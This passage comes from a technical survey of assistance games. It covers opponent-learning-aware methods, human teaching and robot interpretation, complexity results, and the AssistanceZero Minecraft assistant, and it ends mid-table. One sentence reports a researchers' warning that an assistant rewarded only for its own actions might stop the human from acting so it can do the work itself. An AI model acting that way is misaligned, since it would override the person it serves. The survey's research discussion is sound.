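An AI that knows how its partner learns can also choose actions for what they will teach the partner. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, adjusts an agent's policy partly based on how it will affect the other agent's next update. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2021) derive a more general method, Meta-MAPG, in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. In their setting, agents keep their policies fixed for a number of episodes and then all update at once.

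The method estimates how a small change in the AI's starting policy would affect its reward after these updates. The change affects the reward by altering what the AI does now, what it will learn, and what its partner will learn. An earlier method included only the first two effects and so treated the partner's learning as something the AI could not influence. Kim and colleagues give a two-player game in which an agent trained with the earlier method gets worse as training goes on, while one trained with all three effects learns to win.

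The third part can change which task the AI should do first in the kitchen. Suppose the cook does onions in 70 per cent of rounds and two shifts remain. In the first shift, the AI would average 0.7 per round by doing plates and 0.6 by doing onions, so an AI that ignores her learning does plates. After that shift, she changes her share of onions by η times the rate at which a larger share would have changed the team's earnings. That rate is +1 if the AI did plates and −2 if it did onions. With η = 0.1, her share rises to 80 per cent if the AI did plates, and the AI can then earn 0.8 per round. If the AI did onions, her share falls to 50 per cent, and the AI can earn 1.0 per round by doing onions again. The averages for the two shifts sum to 1.5 if the AI starts on plates and 1.6 if it starts on onions, so it should start on onions. With η = 0.05, the sums are 1.45 and 1.40, so it should start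 on plates.

The designer therefore has to know η and several other things about the partner. Meta-MAPG needs the other agents' policy parameters during training, or an approximation inferred from their behaviour. It also needs a set of plausible starting policies for the partner and a rule for how the partner updates, which in the paper is a small step in the direction that raises the partner's own reward. A program has all of these, but for a person the designer would have to estimate how she behaves at first, what she learns from experience, and how much and how often she adjusts. Some people do not adjust in small steps. The informed cook, for example, changes jobs as soon as she hears of a new policy.

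A designer who does know all this can add the partner's current policy to the hidden state, as with the cook's tally, and the AI again faces a single-agent problem.

### Studies in which both sides adapt

There is little evidence for specifying such a model. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviews 50 works and records who adapted to whom.

| Who adapts | Number of works |
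|---|---|
| Nobody | 23 |
| The human, to the AI | 12 |
| The AI, to the human | 8 |
| Both | 7 |

Only 11 of the 50 works followed people beyond a single episode. Moghaddam and Alipour chose works to cover the different kinds of mechanism, so 7 in 50 is not an estimate for the whole field. However, adaptation over time was one of the three topics they searched for, so their selection probably contains more of it than the wider literature does. The seven are also a mixed group, including a catalogue of ways people and robots learn together, a protocol by which people and a classifier teach each other, and an AI mediator that revises its statements as a group's positions change.

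Moghaddam and Alipour propose a design for two-way adaptation with two loops. In the fast loop, the AI observes people, estimates how uncertain it is and decides whether to step in. In the slow loop, it evaluates the results and changes its policy while the people change their habits. They illustrate the design with a factory aisle where two robots carry parts among workers. If an operator repeatedly waves a robot aside, for example, the slow loop treats this as a preference about pace and adjusts the robot's timing. The example is invented and includes no measurements, and they say it supports no general claim. It shows that a designer could assemble such a system from existing parts, but not that the system would help anyone or that the two loops would settle.

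To test this, they suggest following the same human–AI teams over repeated episodes and comparing each result with what the better partner achieves alone. The study would also have to separate the human's learning from the AI's, for example by stopping the AI from updating in a randomly chosen half of the teams. Any improvement over time in those teams comes from the people, and the difference between the two halves shows what the AI's adaptation adds.

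## Teaching and interpretation: what a planning human adds

A person who knows that an AI is learning from her can choose her actions partly to teach it. If the designer models her as someone who acts as if alone, the AI may misinterpret her actions, and the designer overlooks help she would be willing to give.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the loss with a two-move game in which a human and an AI make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that only the human knows. The AI initially considers every value of θ equally likely. The human goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The AI sees her choice, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

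If the human acted as if alone, she would make two of whichever item she valued more. She would make one of each only at θ = 0.5, where all three choices are worth 1. An AI that expects this behaviour and sees her make two staples can infer that θ is below 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once the AI has nothing more to learn, it should act on the mean of its belief about θ, which is 0.25 here. It therefore makes 90 staples, worth 67.5 on average, rather than 50 of each, worth 50. If she makes two paperclips, the AI makes 90 paperclips, and if she makes one of each, it makes 50 of each.

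Now suppose the human knows how the AI will respond. If she makes one paperclip and one staple, the total value is 1 + 50 = 51 for any θ. If she makes two staples, the total is 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ), and if she makes two paperclips, it is 92 paperclips, worth 92θ. Making one of each is therefore her best choice when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. At θ = 0.49, making one of each instead of two staples lowers the value of her own items by 0.02 but raises the total by about 4.1, from 46.92 to 51.

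The AI has no reason to respond differently to her new behaviour. When it sees one of each, its belief covers the range from 41/92 to 51/92, but the mean is still 0.5, so 50 of each is still the best reply. The two policies therefore form an equilibrium.

Averaged over all values of θ, the pair earns 69 when the human acts as if alone. Teaching adds only 25/92, or about 0.27, close to the gain of about 0.28 if the AI knew θ from the start. Both gains are small because in this game the AI already learns most of what it needs from her ordinary choice between paperclips and staples.

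Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example to prove a more general point, their Theorem 3. Write π_E for the policy of a human who acts as if alone, and br(π) for the best response to a policy π. Then there are games in which

br(br(π_E)) ≠ π_E.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning produces the AI's best response to π_E, so deploying that response can give the human a reason to stop following π_E. The theorem shows only that such games exist. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach quickly, even if this loses some reward. A user who does so is a policy-dependent human, because she would have no reason to teach an AI that ignored her.

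### Simulated teachers

In a larger test by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a simulated human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the task. The robot then starts again from a random cell and acts alone. The reward in each cell depends on the cell's distance from each of 3 or 10 known points. Each point has a weight between −1 and 1 that only the human knows.

A human acting as if alone goes straight to the cell with the highest reward and stays there, so the robot learns where that cell is but little else. The simulated teacher instead chooses the path τ that maximises

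φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) measures how much of the path lies near each point, and φ_θ is the average the robot would expect from someone with preferences θ. The first term is the reward along the path. The second is a penalty for misleading the robot, weighted by η. In the example Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate, the teacher visits both areas of high reward.

The experiment used 500 random sets of weights and tried both kinds of demonstration with each. After the teaching demonstrations, the robot lost less reward and its estimate was closer to the truth on two other measures (p < 0.0001 for all three). This held with 3 points and with 10. A follow-up varied how close to optimal the robot expected the demonstrations to be, and teaching worked best at an intermediate setting. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing, while one that expects perfection predicts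 the same path for many different preferences, so the teacher cannot distinguish them.

In the cooking task that Malik and colleagues studied, teaching changes what the human does in the first step. The robot starts with meat in either case. A human who acts as if alone chooses at random among the ingredients that suit her recipe: bread or meat for a sandwich, and bread, meat or tomatoes for soup. If the robot sees her choose bread, it should assign the sandwich a probability of only (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6. In the best pair of policies, the human prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing makes no progress on the meal, but the robot can infer that she wants a sandwich, because she would have prepared tomatoes if she had wanted soup.

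Malik and colleagues varied the number of recipes and found that the best human-robot pair always made the right meal. When the human acted as if alone and the robot expected her to, the pair failed up to half the time.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) isolates the effect of interpretation by simulating two robots with a human who acts the same way in both cases. She wants soup, but each robot wrongly believes she wants salad. In the second turn she waits. The literal robot, which interprets her actions as if she were working alone, never works out that she wants soup and does not complete it. The pragmatic robot expects her to be teaching, so it reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, and it completes the soup. With four recipes and a human who made occasional errors, a teaching human and a pragmatic robot made the right meal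 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. When the human made many errors, the rates were 29 and 24 per cent.

In those comparisons, the human and the robot change together. Malik and colleagues also tested every combination of the two in a task with four recipes. This table gives the percentage of meals made correctly.

| Human's actual behaviour | Robot expects teaching, no errors | Robot expects teaching, some errors | Robot expects her to act as if alone, no errors | Robot expects her to act as if alone, some errors |
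|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, no errors | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Teaches, some errors | 96 | 97 | 97 | 75 |
| Acts as if alone, no errors | 74 | 69 | 70 | 67 |
| Acts as if alone, some errors | 36 | 41 | 38 | 48 |

Success depends much more on whether the human teaches than on what the robot expects. A robot that expected an error-free human working alone did as well with a teacher as the robots that expected teaching. (The 74 in the third row should not exceed the 70, because the robot that scored 70 is designed as the best response to that human. The difference probably comes from random variation or approximate computation.) So a designer could get much of the benefit in this task from a simple robot if people teach it.

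### Whether people teach

The evidence that people do this with robots is thin. Malik and colleagues ran what they call a very preliminary pilot, in which 12 people cooked two-step meals with two virtual robots. Overall, the robot that expected teaching was only marginally more successful than the one that did not (p = 0.08). It did significantly better when there were five possible recipes, but about the same with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it.

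The researchers told participants which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and which was an "observer" that did not. These labels may have affected both their behaviour and their ratings. Even so, many participants said they behaved similarly with both robots, and one said she always picked ingredients that would quickly eliminate the wrong recipes.

There is better evidence that people teach other people. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) found in two experiments that people act differently when they are showing a task instead of just doing it. In one experiment, 60 people crossed a grid to a goal worth 10 points. The tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty. Some participants earned points only for themselves. Others were told that another person would watch their demonstration and then act in a different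 grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. These participants were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles repeatedly. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which does not model teaching, also learned more from the people who were showing.

People can also be the ones interpreting an AI's messages. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, asked 114 people to monitor four drones with the help of a voice assistant. One version of the assistant announced every problem in full. The other left out whatever it predicted the listener would know from a briefing, so that "battery low" might stand for "drone 3, battery low". Participants understood the short alerts almost as reliably as the full ones, and they detected more problems overall. The theory behind the assistant predicted that the best-informed listeners would benefit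 most, but people whose briefing had covered few of the problems benefited most.

The study shows that people can work out what a machine has left unsaid when they have a reason to, but not that they expect a machine to work out what they leave unsaid. Das and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that people read less into an ambiguous message when they believed it came from ChatGPT rather than a person.

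### Agreeing on what an action means

In the cooking task, bread would have been as clear a signal as waiting if the robot had known that the human always starts soup with tomatoes. The human and the robot can often assign meanings to actions in more than one way, and they have to use the same one.

Fisac and colleagues give the example of a human who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. She should press the button that matches the object she wants if the robot brings objects that match the button, and the other button if the robot does the opposite. Both pairs of policies are equilibria, and in both she always gets the object she wants. But if she follows one convention and the robot follows the other, she gets the wrong object every time, whereas a robot that ignored the buttons and guessed would be right half the time.

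Computing the best pair doesn't remove this difficulty, because the designer can't make a person follow their half of the pair. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the coordination problem to future work. An AI that learns with copies of itself can settle on a convention that no person shares, as later experiments in a cooking game showed.

Fisac and colleagues replace the perfectly rational human with a Boltzmann-rational one. Her probability of choosing an action depends on Q, the team's expected future reward from that action, given her goal and the robot's current belief. The robot uses these probabilities to update its belief. But Q depends on how the robot will update its belief, so the human's choices and the robot's interpretation have to be solved for together. There may be several solutions in which the choices and the interpretation are consistent with each other. Fisac and colleagues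 suggest that people tend to converge on the most salient one, such as blue for blue, and that robots will need to account for this.

### Expecting the wrong human

Even if there is only one sensible convention, the robot may not know whether a particular person is teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives an example in which a human shows a robot whether it may walk on the grass. Walking on the pavement is always allowed. A literal human, who acts as if alone, uses the grass and the pavement equally often when both are allowed. A teaching human always walks on the grass when it is allowed, to show the robot that it is.

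Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed and sees the human on the pavement. A literal robot lowers that probability to 1/3, and a pragmatic robot lowers it to 0. If the human is teaching, the literal robot's conclusion is too weak. If she is literal and grass is allowed, she still takes the pavement half the time, and the pragmatic robot then becomes wrongly certain that grass is not allowed.

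Milli and Dragan prove that expecting teaching from a literal human is at least as costly as the reverse mistake, in any game where the human and the robot share a reward. Let H₀ be the literal human and R₀ the best response to her. Let H₁ be a teaching human who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ would, and let R₁ be the best response to H₁. If U is the shared payoff, then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

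The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁, the second because H₁ improves on H₀ when the robot is R₀, and the third because R₀ is the best response to H₀. The human doesn't have to be rational, as long as she teaches well enough that the literal robot benefits.

The ranking assumes that the literal robot makes the best possible use of literal behaviour, which a learning program may not do. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) trained artificial learners with artificial teachers and scored the learners on how well they inferred and reached goals. With only 100 demonstrations per goal, literal learners with naive teachers scored 0.15. Pragmatic learners scored 0.52 with naive teachers and 0.62 with teachers who were trying to be informative. So a pragmatic learner can do better even with a naive teacher, if the literal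 alternative is far from optimal.

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on the grid demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot with literal people inferred the rewards less accurately than the literal robot with people who were teaching. When people were teaching, the pragmatic robot was also slightly less accurate than the literal one, but the difference was not statistically significant. This was surprising because the model of teaching came from cognitive science and its parameters had been chosen to match these people.

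One reason may be that the teaching model was the better description of only 70 per cent of the people who were asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90 per cent, and the literal robot's hardly changed. But that drop would still have left the pragmatic robot ahead, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

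A natural remedy is to give the robot a human model that predicts behaviour better. Milli and Dragan tried a mixture of the literal and teaching models, which fitted the demonstrations much better than either alone, and the robot's inferences did not improve. They also construct an example in which the model that predicts better infers worse. In terms of the cook, suppose the records contain three sandwiches, which she began with bread, bread and meat, and six soups, which she began with meat twice and tomatoes four times. Two models agree about sandwiches but differ about soup:

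| | Soup starts with meat | Soup starts with tomatoes | Probability of soup after meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Model 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Model 1 matches the records exactly and makes them four times as likely as Model 2 does. But two of the three meals that began with meat were soups, so Model 2 gives the better inference. The robot starts by treating soup and sandwiches as equally likely, although soup is twice as common, and the error in Model 2 happens to compensate. With the right starting odds, Model 1 would also give the better inference. The example shows that correcting one error in a robot's assumptions can make its inferences worse if other errors remain, as they will for most designers.

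### One round of reasoning

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the comparison should cover more than accuracy, because a literal robot can leave a person with no way to correct it. In their example, a human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build either a square or an L. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player has one more to place. The square needs both new blocks beside the stack, while the L needs one beside it and one on top. Each correct block scores 1 and each incorrect block scores −1.

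Suppose the human wants the square and puts a block at the side. A literal human who wanted the L would do the same half the time. If the robot's prior probability for the square is b, its new probability is therefore

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b).

For b = 0.2 this is 1/3, so the robot still expects the L and puts its block on top. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the L and puts its own block at the side. She gets an L either way. The same is true whenever b is below 1/3, and assuming she is more rational does not help. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use the term "inference ceiling" for this limit on what the robot can conclude.

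Their method, *pragmatic–pedagogic best response*, uses the same four characters as Milli and Dragan's ranking. For each action a literal human could take, it computes what a literal robot would believe and how that robot would respond, with occasional errors. It then computes which actions a teaching human would choose, given those responses, and interprets the real human's actions as if she were that teacher.

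With b = 0.2 and a moderate error rate, the imagined literal robot puts its block at the side 34 per cent of the time after she puts hers there, and on top 12 per cent of the time after she puts hers on top. If she wants the L, she should start on top, which earns 1.76 on average, compared with 1.32 for starting at the side. If she wants the square, she should start at the side, which earns 0.68 on average, while starting on top loses 0.24. A pragmatic robot can therefore infer the square from a block at the side and the L from a block on top, whatever its prior. She gives up no reward by signalling, because each signal is also a correct move towards the shape she wants.

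The two actions differ in value only because the human imagines that the literal robot sometimes errs. If it never erred, both starts would earn 2 with the L and 0 with the square, so she would have no reason to prefer either. As its errors become rarer, the differences shrink exponentially, and only a very precise human would act on them. The method avoids this difficulty by assuming that she is perfectly rational and acts on any difference, however small.

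Before returning an answer, the algorithm checks two conditions. No action may be a best choice for more than one goal, and every signal, followed by the robot's best reply, must yield as much reward as the pair could have obtained if the robot had known the goal from the start. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game that meets both conditions action-separable, and they prove that the method is exact for such games. The robot knows the goal after one action, and from then on the pair obtains the full-information value, which no pair of policies can exceed. The calculation takes about as long as planning with a known goal.

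Many games fail the checks. Every goal needs its own action, so there can't be more goals than actions, which rules out the Minecraft task with its 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The paperclip game has infinitely many values of θ but only three human actions. At θ = 0.49, the human also has to give up some reward to send the right signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave to future work those games in which one action can narrow down the goals without identifying a single one.

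The block example also lets us quantify the disagreement with Milli and Dragan. With b = 0.2 and robots that make no errors, the average scores are as follows.

| | Human acts as if alone | Human teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic robot | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The scores follow Milli and Dragan's ranking. The pragmatic robot is better on average if more than half of people teach. If b is 0.1, the literal robot guesses correctly more often, and the pragmatic robot is better only if more than 78 per cent of people teach.

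But the two robots fail different people. The literal robot fails everyone who wants the square, whatever they do, while the pragmatic robot fails people who want the L and happen to start at the side, which they can avoid without losing anything by starting on top. A designer who expects people to use the robot repeatedly might therefore choose the pragmatic one even if few of them teach at first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method only by computing beliefs in the block example for different priors and levels of rationality, so we don't yet know whether people would learn the convention.

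## The cost of computing a solution

The one-round method is fast because it covers only games in which a single action can reveal the human's goal. For other assistance games, a designer needs a more general algorithm. Its running time depends on whether the designer holds the human's policy fixed or solves for it, and on how much the AI cannot see.

### From one agent to two

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how the time or memory needed to solve it grows with the length of its description. Garrido-Merchán collects the standard results for exact solutions when the designer knows the model.

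| Problem | Difficulty | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | P-complete | Finitely many states and actions, discounted reward |
| POMDP | PSPACE-complete | Fixed number of steps |
| Dec-POMDP | NEXP-complete | At least two agents, fewer steps than states |

P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Known algorithms for the hardest PSPACE problems take exponential time, though nobody has proved that they must. NEXP contains problems for which even checking a proposed solution can take exponential time, and no polynomial-time algorithm exists for the hardest of them. A problem is complete for a class if it is one of the hardest in that class. If the number of steps is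 unlimited, no algorithm can solve every POMDP or Dec-POMDP.

An MDP is easy to solve only relative to its number of states, and that number becomes enormous if the state has to include everything a cook remembers from a whole shift.

Adding a second agent with the same actions and observations squares the number of possible policy combinations. If an agent has two actions and makes one of two observations after each step, a three-step policy has to specify an action at the start, one after each possible first observation, and one after each possible sequence of two observations. That makes seven choices and 2⁷ = 128 policies, so two such agents have 128² = 16,384 pairs of policies. Over ten steps, the number of pairs has 616 digits.

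A single agent also has a vast number of possible policies, but it can use its belief to work out the best action after each history separately. With two agents, one agent's best action after a given history depends on what the other would do after every history the other might have seen, so an algorithm can't choose the actions one history at a time.

### Hidden goals and offers of help

A hidden-goal MDP is a POMDP in which the user's policy is given and the assistant can see everything except a goal that never changes. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) proved that, despite these restrictions, the problem is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a deterministic effect. Deterministic effects make POMDPs in general easier to solve, but not hidden-goal MDPs, because the user may still choose actions at random.

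In a short proof by Fern and colleagues, the user and the assistant take turns setting variables to true or false. The user's goal is one of several conditions, and the team earns 1 if that condition holds at the end. The user sets her variables by coin toss, so her actions reveal nothing about her goal. The assistant can be sure of earning 1 only if it can satisfy every condition however the coin lands.

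Suppose the user sets x and the assistant then sets y. If the possible goals are "x or y is true" and "x or y is false", the assistant can satisfy both by giving y the opposite value from x. If the second goal is instead "x is true or y is false", no value of y satisfies both goals when x is false. The assistant's best average success rate is then 3/4, assuming the two goals are equally likely and x is equally likely to be true or false. When the user and assistant take turns setting many variables, deciding whether the assistant can always succeed is a classic PSPACE-complete problem.

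Real users seldom conceal their goals until the last moment, so Fern and colleagues also study an easier case, the helper-action MDP. Before each of the user's actions, the assistant offers to help with one possible action, for example by opening a door she might walk through. If she considers that action good for her goal, she takes it and the team earns a bonus of 1. If not, she ignores the offer without penalty.

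Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete when the environment is random, but a simple rule comes close. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that are consistent with everything the user has done, and it makes the offer that suits the largest share of them, weighted by their initial probabilities. Each refusal removes at least half of the remaining weight:

- If the offer suited at least half of it, a refusal rules out all the goals it suited.
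- If it suited less than half, then so does the action the user takes instead, and her choice rules out every goal which that action does not suit.

With 1,000 equally likely folders, a user therefore refuses at most nine offers before the assistant knows enough to stop making mistakes. When the probabilities are unequal, the average number of refusals is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, which measures the initial uncertainty in bits. An assistant that knew the goal would never be refused, so the same bound applies to the reward lost by not knowing it. If the user has only one acceptable action for each situation and goal, the rule earns the highest possible average reward.

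Under this rule, the assistant never makes an offer in order to learn something, and it doesn't need to, because there is no penalty for a wrong offer. In Fern and colleagues' experiments with more general assistants, looking further ahead improved performance slightly but took much more computation.

### A coordinator who plans for both

If the human's policy is not given, an assistance game is a Dec-POMDP, but it is easier to solve than the table suggests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a construction by Nayyar and colleagues (2013) to show that it isn't as hard as a general Dec-POMDP.

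The construction adds an imaginary coordinator who knows whatever both players know. In the kitchen, this is the food prepared so far and all past actions, but not θ. The coordinator chooses the robot's action directly, but because the human's best action depends on θ, it gives her a rule, such as "prepare bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". Since the coordinator knows the rule, it can infer which recipe she wants from what she prepares.

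The coordinator is a single agent, and its problem is a POMDP whose hidden state is one of only |S| · |Θ| pairs (s, θ). In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state would also have to include everything each agent has privately observed, which grows with every step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that for every pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same total reward. Solving the coordinator's POMDP therefore gives the best pair of policies.

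This moves much of the difficulty into the number of actions. A rule assigns one of |A_H| actions to each of |Θ| goals, and the coordinator combines it with one of |A_R| actions for the robot, so it has

|A_H|^|Θ| · |A_R|

actions at every step. With three actions each and six recipes, that is 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187, although the robot itself has only three. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the reduced problem may still be very hard for this reason.

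Garrido-Merchán explains that, for Dec-POMDPs in general, no cleverer translation into a POMDP is likely to avoid exponential growth. In an assistance game, however, it helps that the human knows θ as well as everything the robot knows.

### Computing the human's choice from the AI's plan

Malik and colleagues use that feature to remove the rules from the search. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. A plan σ for the robot consists of an action a_R to take now and a follow-up plan v(a_H) for each action the human might take. Let α_σ(s, θ) be the reward the pair will earn from state s if the goal is θ and the robot follows σ. The algorithm has already computed these values for the follow-up plans, so it can calculate what each human action would lead to:

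Q_H(s, θ, a_H, σ) = Σ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) α_{v(a_H)}(s′, θ),

where the sum runs over the next states s′. A rational human who knows the plan takes the action with the highest Q_H. The value of the plan is therefore

α_σ(s, θ) = r(s; θ) + γ max Q_H(s, θ, a_H, σ),

where the maximum is over her actions. This is the usual backward step for a POMDP, known as a Bellman update, with her best choice inserted.

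Suppose the meal must be ready after two steps and the robot's plan is to prepare meat and then bread, whatever she does. If she wants soup, starting with tomatoes earns 1, because she can add the second unit of tomatoes while the robot adds the bread. Any other start earns 0. If she wants a sandwich, starting with bread earns 1, and so does waiting on the first step. The plan is therefore worth 1 for either recipe. If the robot instead finished with tomatoes, the plan would be worth 1 for soup and 0 for a sandwich.

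For each plan, the algorithm compares her four actions separately for each recipe. With two recipes, it compares 8 values, while the coordinator would consider 4² = 16 rules. With ten recipes, the numbers are 40 and more than a million. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is optimal and that the algorithm reduces the time and memory needed for each backward step by a factor of |A_H|^|Θ|.

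They timed both methods in a kitchen with two ingredients, where each player has three actions.

| Recipes | Coordinator's actions | Time with the coordinator | Time with the modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | Out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | 729 | Out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | Out of memory | 0.31 s |

Adding a third ingredient slowed both methods more than adding recipes did. With three ingredients, the modified update took five seconds, and the coordinator method had not finished after two hours.

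For larger kitchens, Malik and colleagues made the same change to approximate algorithms, including POMCP, which estimates a plan's value by simulating many continuations. With four ingredients, four recipes and 30,000 simulations, the modified version earned an average of 0.63, compared with 0.43 for the original. With six or seven ingredients, only the modified version could solve the task. One of the problems they solved had about 10¹⁰ states.

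The human doesn't have to be perfectly rational. The maximum can be replaced by an average over her actions, weighted by the probability that she takes each one, as long as those probabilities depend only on her Q-values, as they do under the Boltzmann rule. The computation takes no longer. But this human still knows the robot's plan and correctly works out the value of every action, so she errs only in choosing among them.

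Those errors can also make working backwards unreliable. Suppose she follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 4 and has a good action worth 1 and a bad one worth 0. She takes the bad action 1.8 per cent of the time, so the average value is 0.982. If a better response from the robot raised the bad action's value to 0.25, she would take it 4.7 per cent of the time, and the average would fall to 0.964. Improving a follow-up plan can therefore lower the overall value, which cannot happen with a rational human. An algorithm that discards inferior follow-up plans as it goes may miss the best policy for someone who makes mistakes.

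### When the fixed human is unknown

So far the designer has known either the human's policy or how she chooses it. If the AI instead has to learn her policy by working with her, its problem can be hard even when that policy is fixed. If her policy depends only on the current state, the AI is learning an ordinary MDP. But *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) proves that a fixed policy that depends on history can make the AI's task exponentially harder.

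The proof turns any POMDP into a game with a partner who remembers everything. After each AI action, the partner's action determines what the AI observes next. She picks each observation with the probability it would have had in the POMDP after the same history. The AI can see the whole state of the game, but the information it needs is in the partner's memory. Since some POMDPs take exponentially many attempts to learn, learning to play with some partners does too.

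Regret here is measured against the best fixed policy that depends only on the state and the step. Over K episodes of H steps each, worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to the smaller of K and 2^H. For H = 20, the AI could keep losing reward at a constant rate for about a million episodes. A cook would cause this if she did her part in the final round only when the AI had followed one secret sequence of jobs, and gave no hint before then.

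Liu and colleagues prove nearly the same bound for a partner with no memory who picks one of H fixed policies at random before each episode. Such a partner is much like a human with a hidden goal, when the AI doesn't know how she acts for each goal. They also give an algorithm for the case where she reveals her policy after each episode. Its regret compared with policies of this simple kind grows only as √K, though it may need exponential computation.

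The results are stated for opponents, but the bounds do not depend on the partner's payoff. Like the earlier worst-case results, they allow for hostile partners, and they rule out a general guarantee that follows just from the human's policy being fixed.

### AssistanceZero

A designer can avoid most of this on-the-job learning by building a human model from records and training the AI with it in simulation. Laidlaw and colleagues did this for their Minecraft assistant, which has to infer the intended house from more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. Neither the exact methods nor the simple offer rule would help much here. If all the houses were equally likely, the entropy bound would allow about 1,300 refusals, while the simulated human takes only about 200 building actions in the task.

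The human and the assistant move around a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, where they can place and break blocks. They have more than 20,000 actions, though only a small share are possible at any moment. An action that brings the building closer to the plan scores 1, and a mistaken one loses 1. Laidlaw and colleagues used separate houses for training and testing.

Holding the human model fixed leaves a single-agent problem, so the researchers first tried PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a popular learning method that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. PPO easily learned to build known houses but was almost useless as an assistant. The table gives averages over 1,000 test episodes with a human model trained by imitation.

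| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| PPO without memory, rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| The same, with extra training to place correct blocks | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

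Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because the reward was too noisy for it to learn what the human wanted and how to help at the same time. The shared reward depends largely on what the human does, and even a sensible guess about the house is sometimes wrong. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks are mistakes, so it learns to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions reduces the noise, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn this could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the human from acting so it can do the work itself.

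AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search, in which the program simulates sequences of moves before choosing one. To simulate a move, the search has to know what happens next and how much it scores. In chess the rules give the answers, but here both depend on the hidden house. The AssistanceZero network therefore takes the history so far and produces four outputs:

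- which actions look promising;
- how much reward is still to come;
- the probability of each type of block at each location in the finished house;
- the human's next action.

The search uses the last two to estimate the score and the next state. Predicting the house block by block makes 10⁴⁰⁰ goals manageable, because the network needs about 11,000 probabilities instead of one for each house. Those probabilities are enough to calculate the expected score for placing a block, since each block scores separately.

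Training alternates between playing episodes with the human model, in which the assistant uses the search to choose its actions, and updating the network. The network learns to reproduce the search's choices and to predict the true house, the human model's actions and the rewards that followed. The true house is available because the training program chose it. An extra term keeps the network's predictions from shifting too far towards the houses in the most recent episodes.

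With AssistanceZero, the human model completed more of the house than it did alone and took 42 fewer actions. The result was the same when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search during testing and used only the network's first output. The search therefore mattered during training, and AssistanceZero's advantage over PPO did not come from extra computation during use.

### Which human model to train with

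These results hold for one simulated human, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. They recorded five people over 18 episodes. People played alone in half the episodes and with an experienced player as the assistant in the other half. Two models learned to build by maximising reward, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero, and used no recordings. Three learned to imitate the recordings, one from the solo episodes, one from the assisted episodes and one from both. The last three used piKL, which starts from an imitation model and uses tree search to favour actions that are both human-like and rewarding.

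This table compares the models when they build alone. Prediction error is cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to what people did. The table shows the versions of imitation and piKL trained on all the recordings.

| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes | House completed after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
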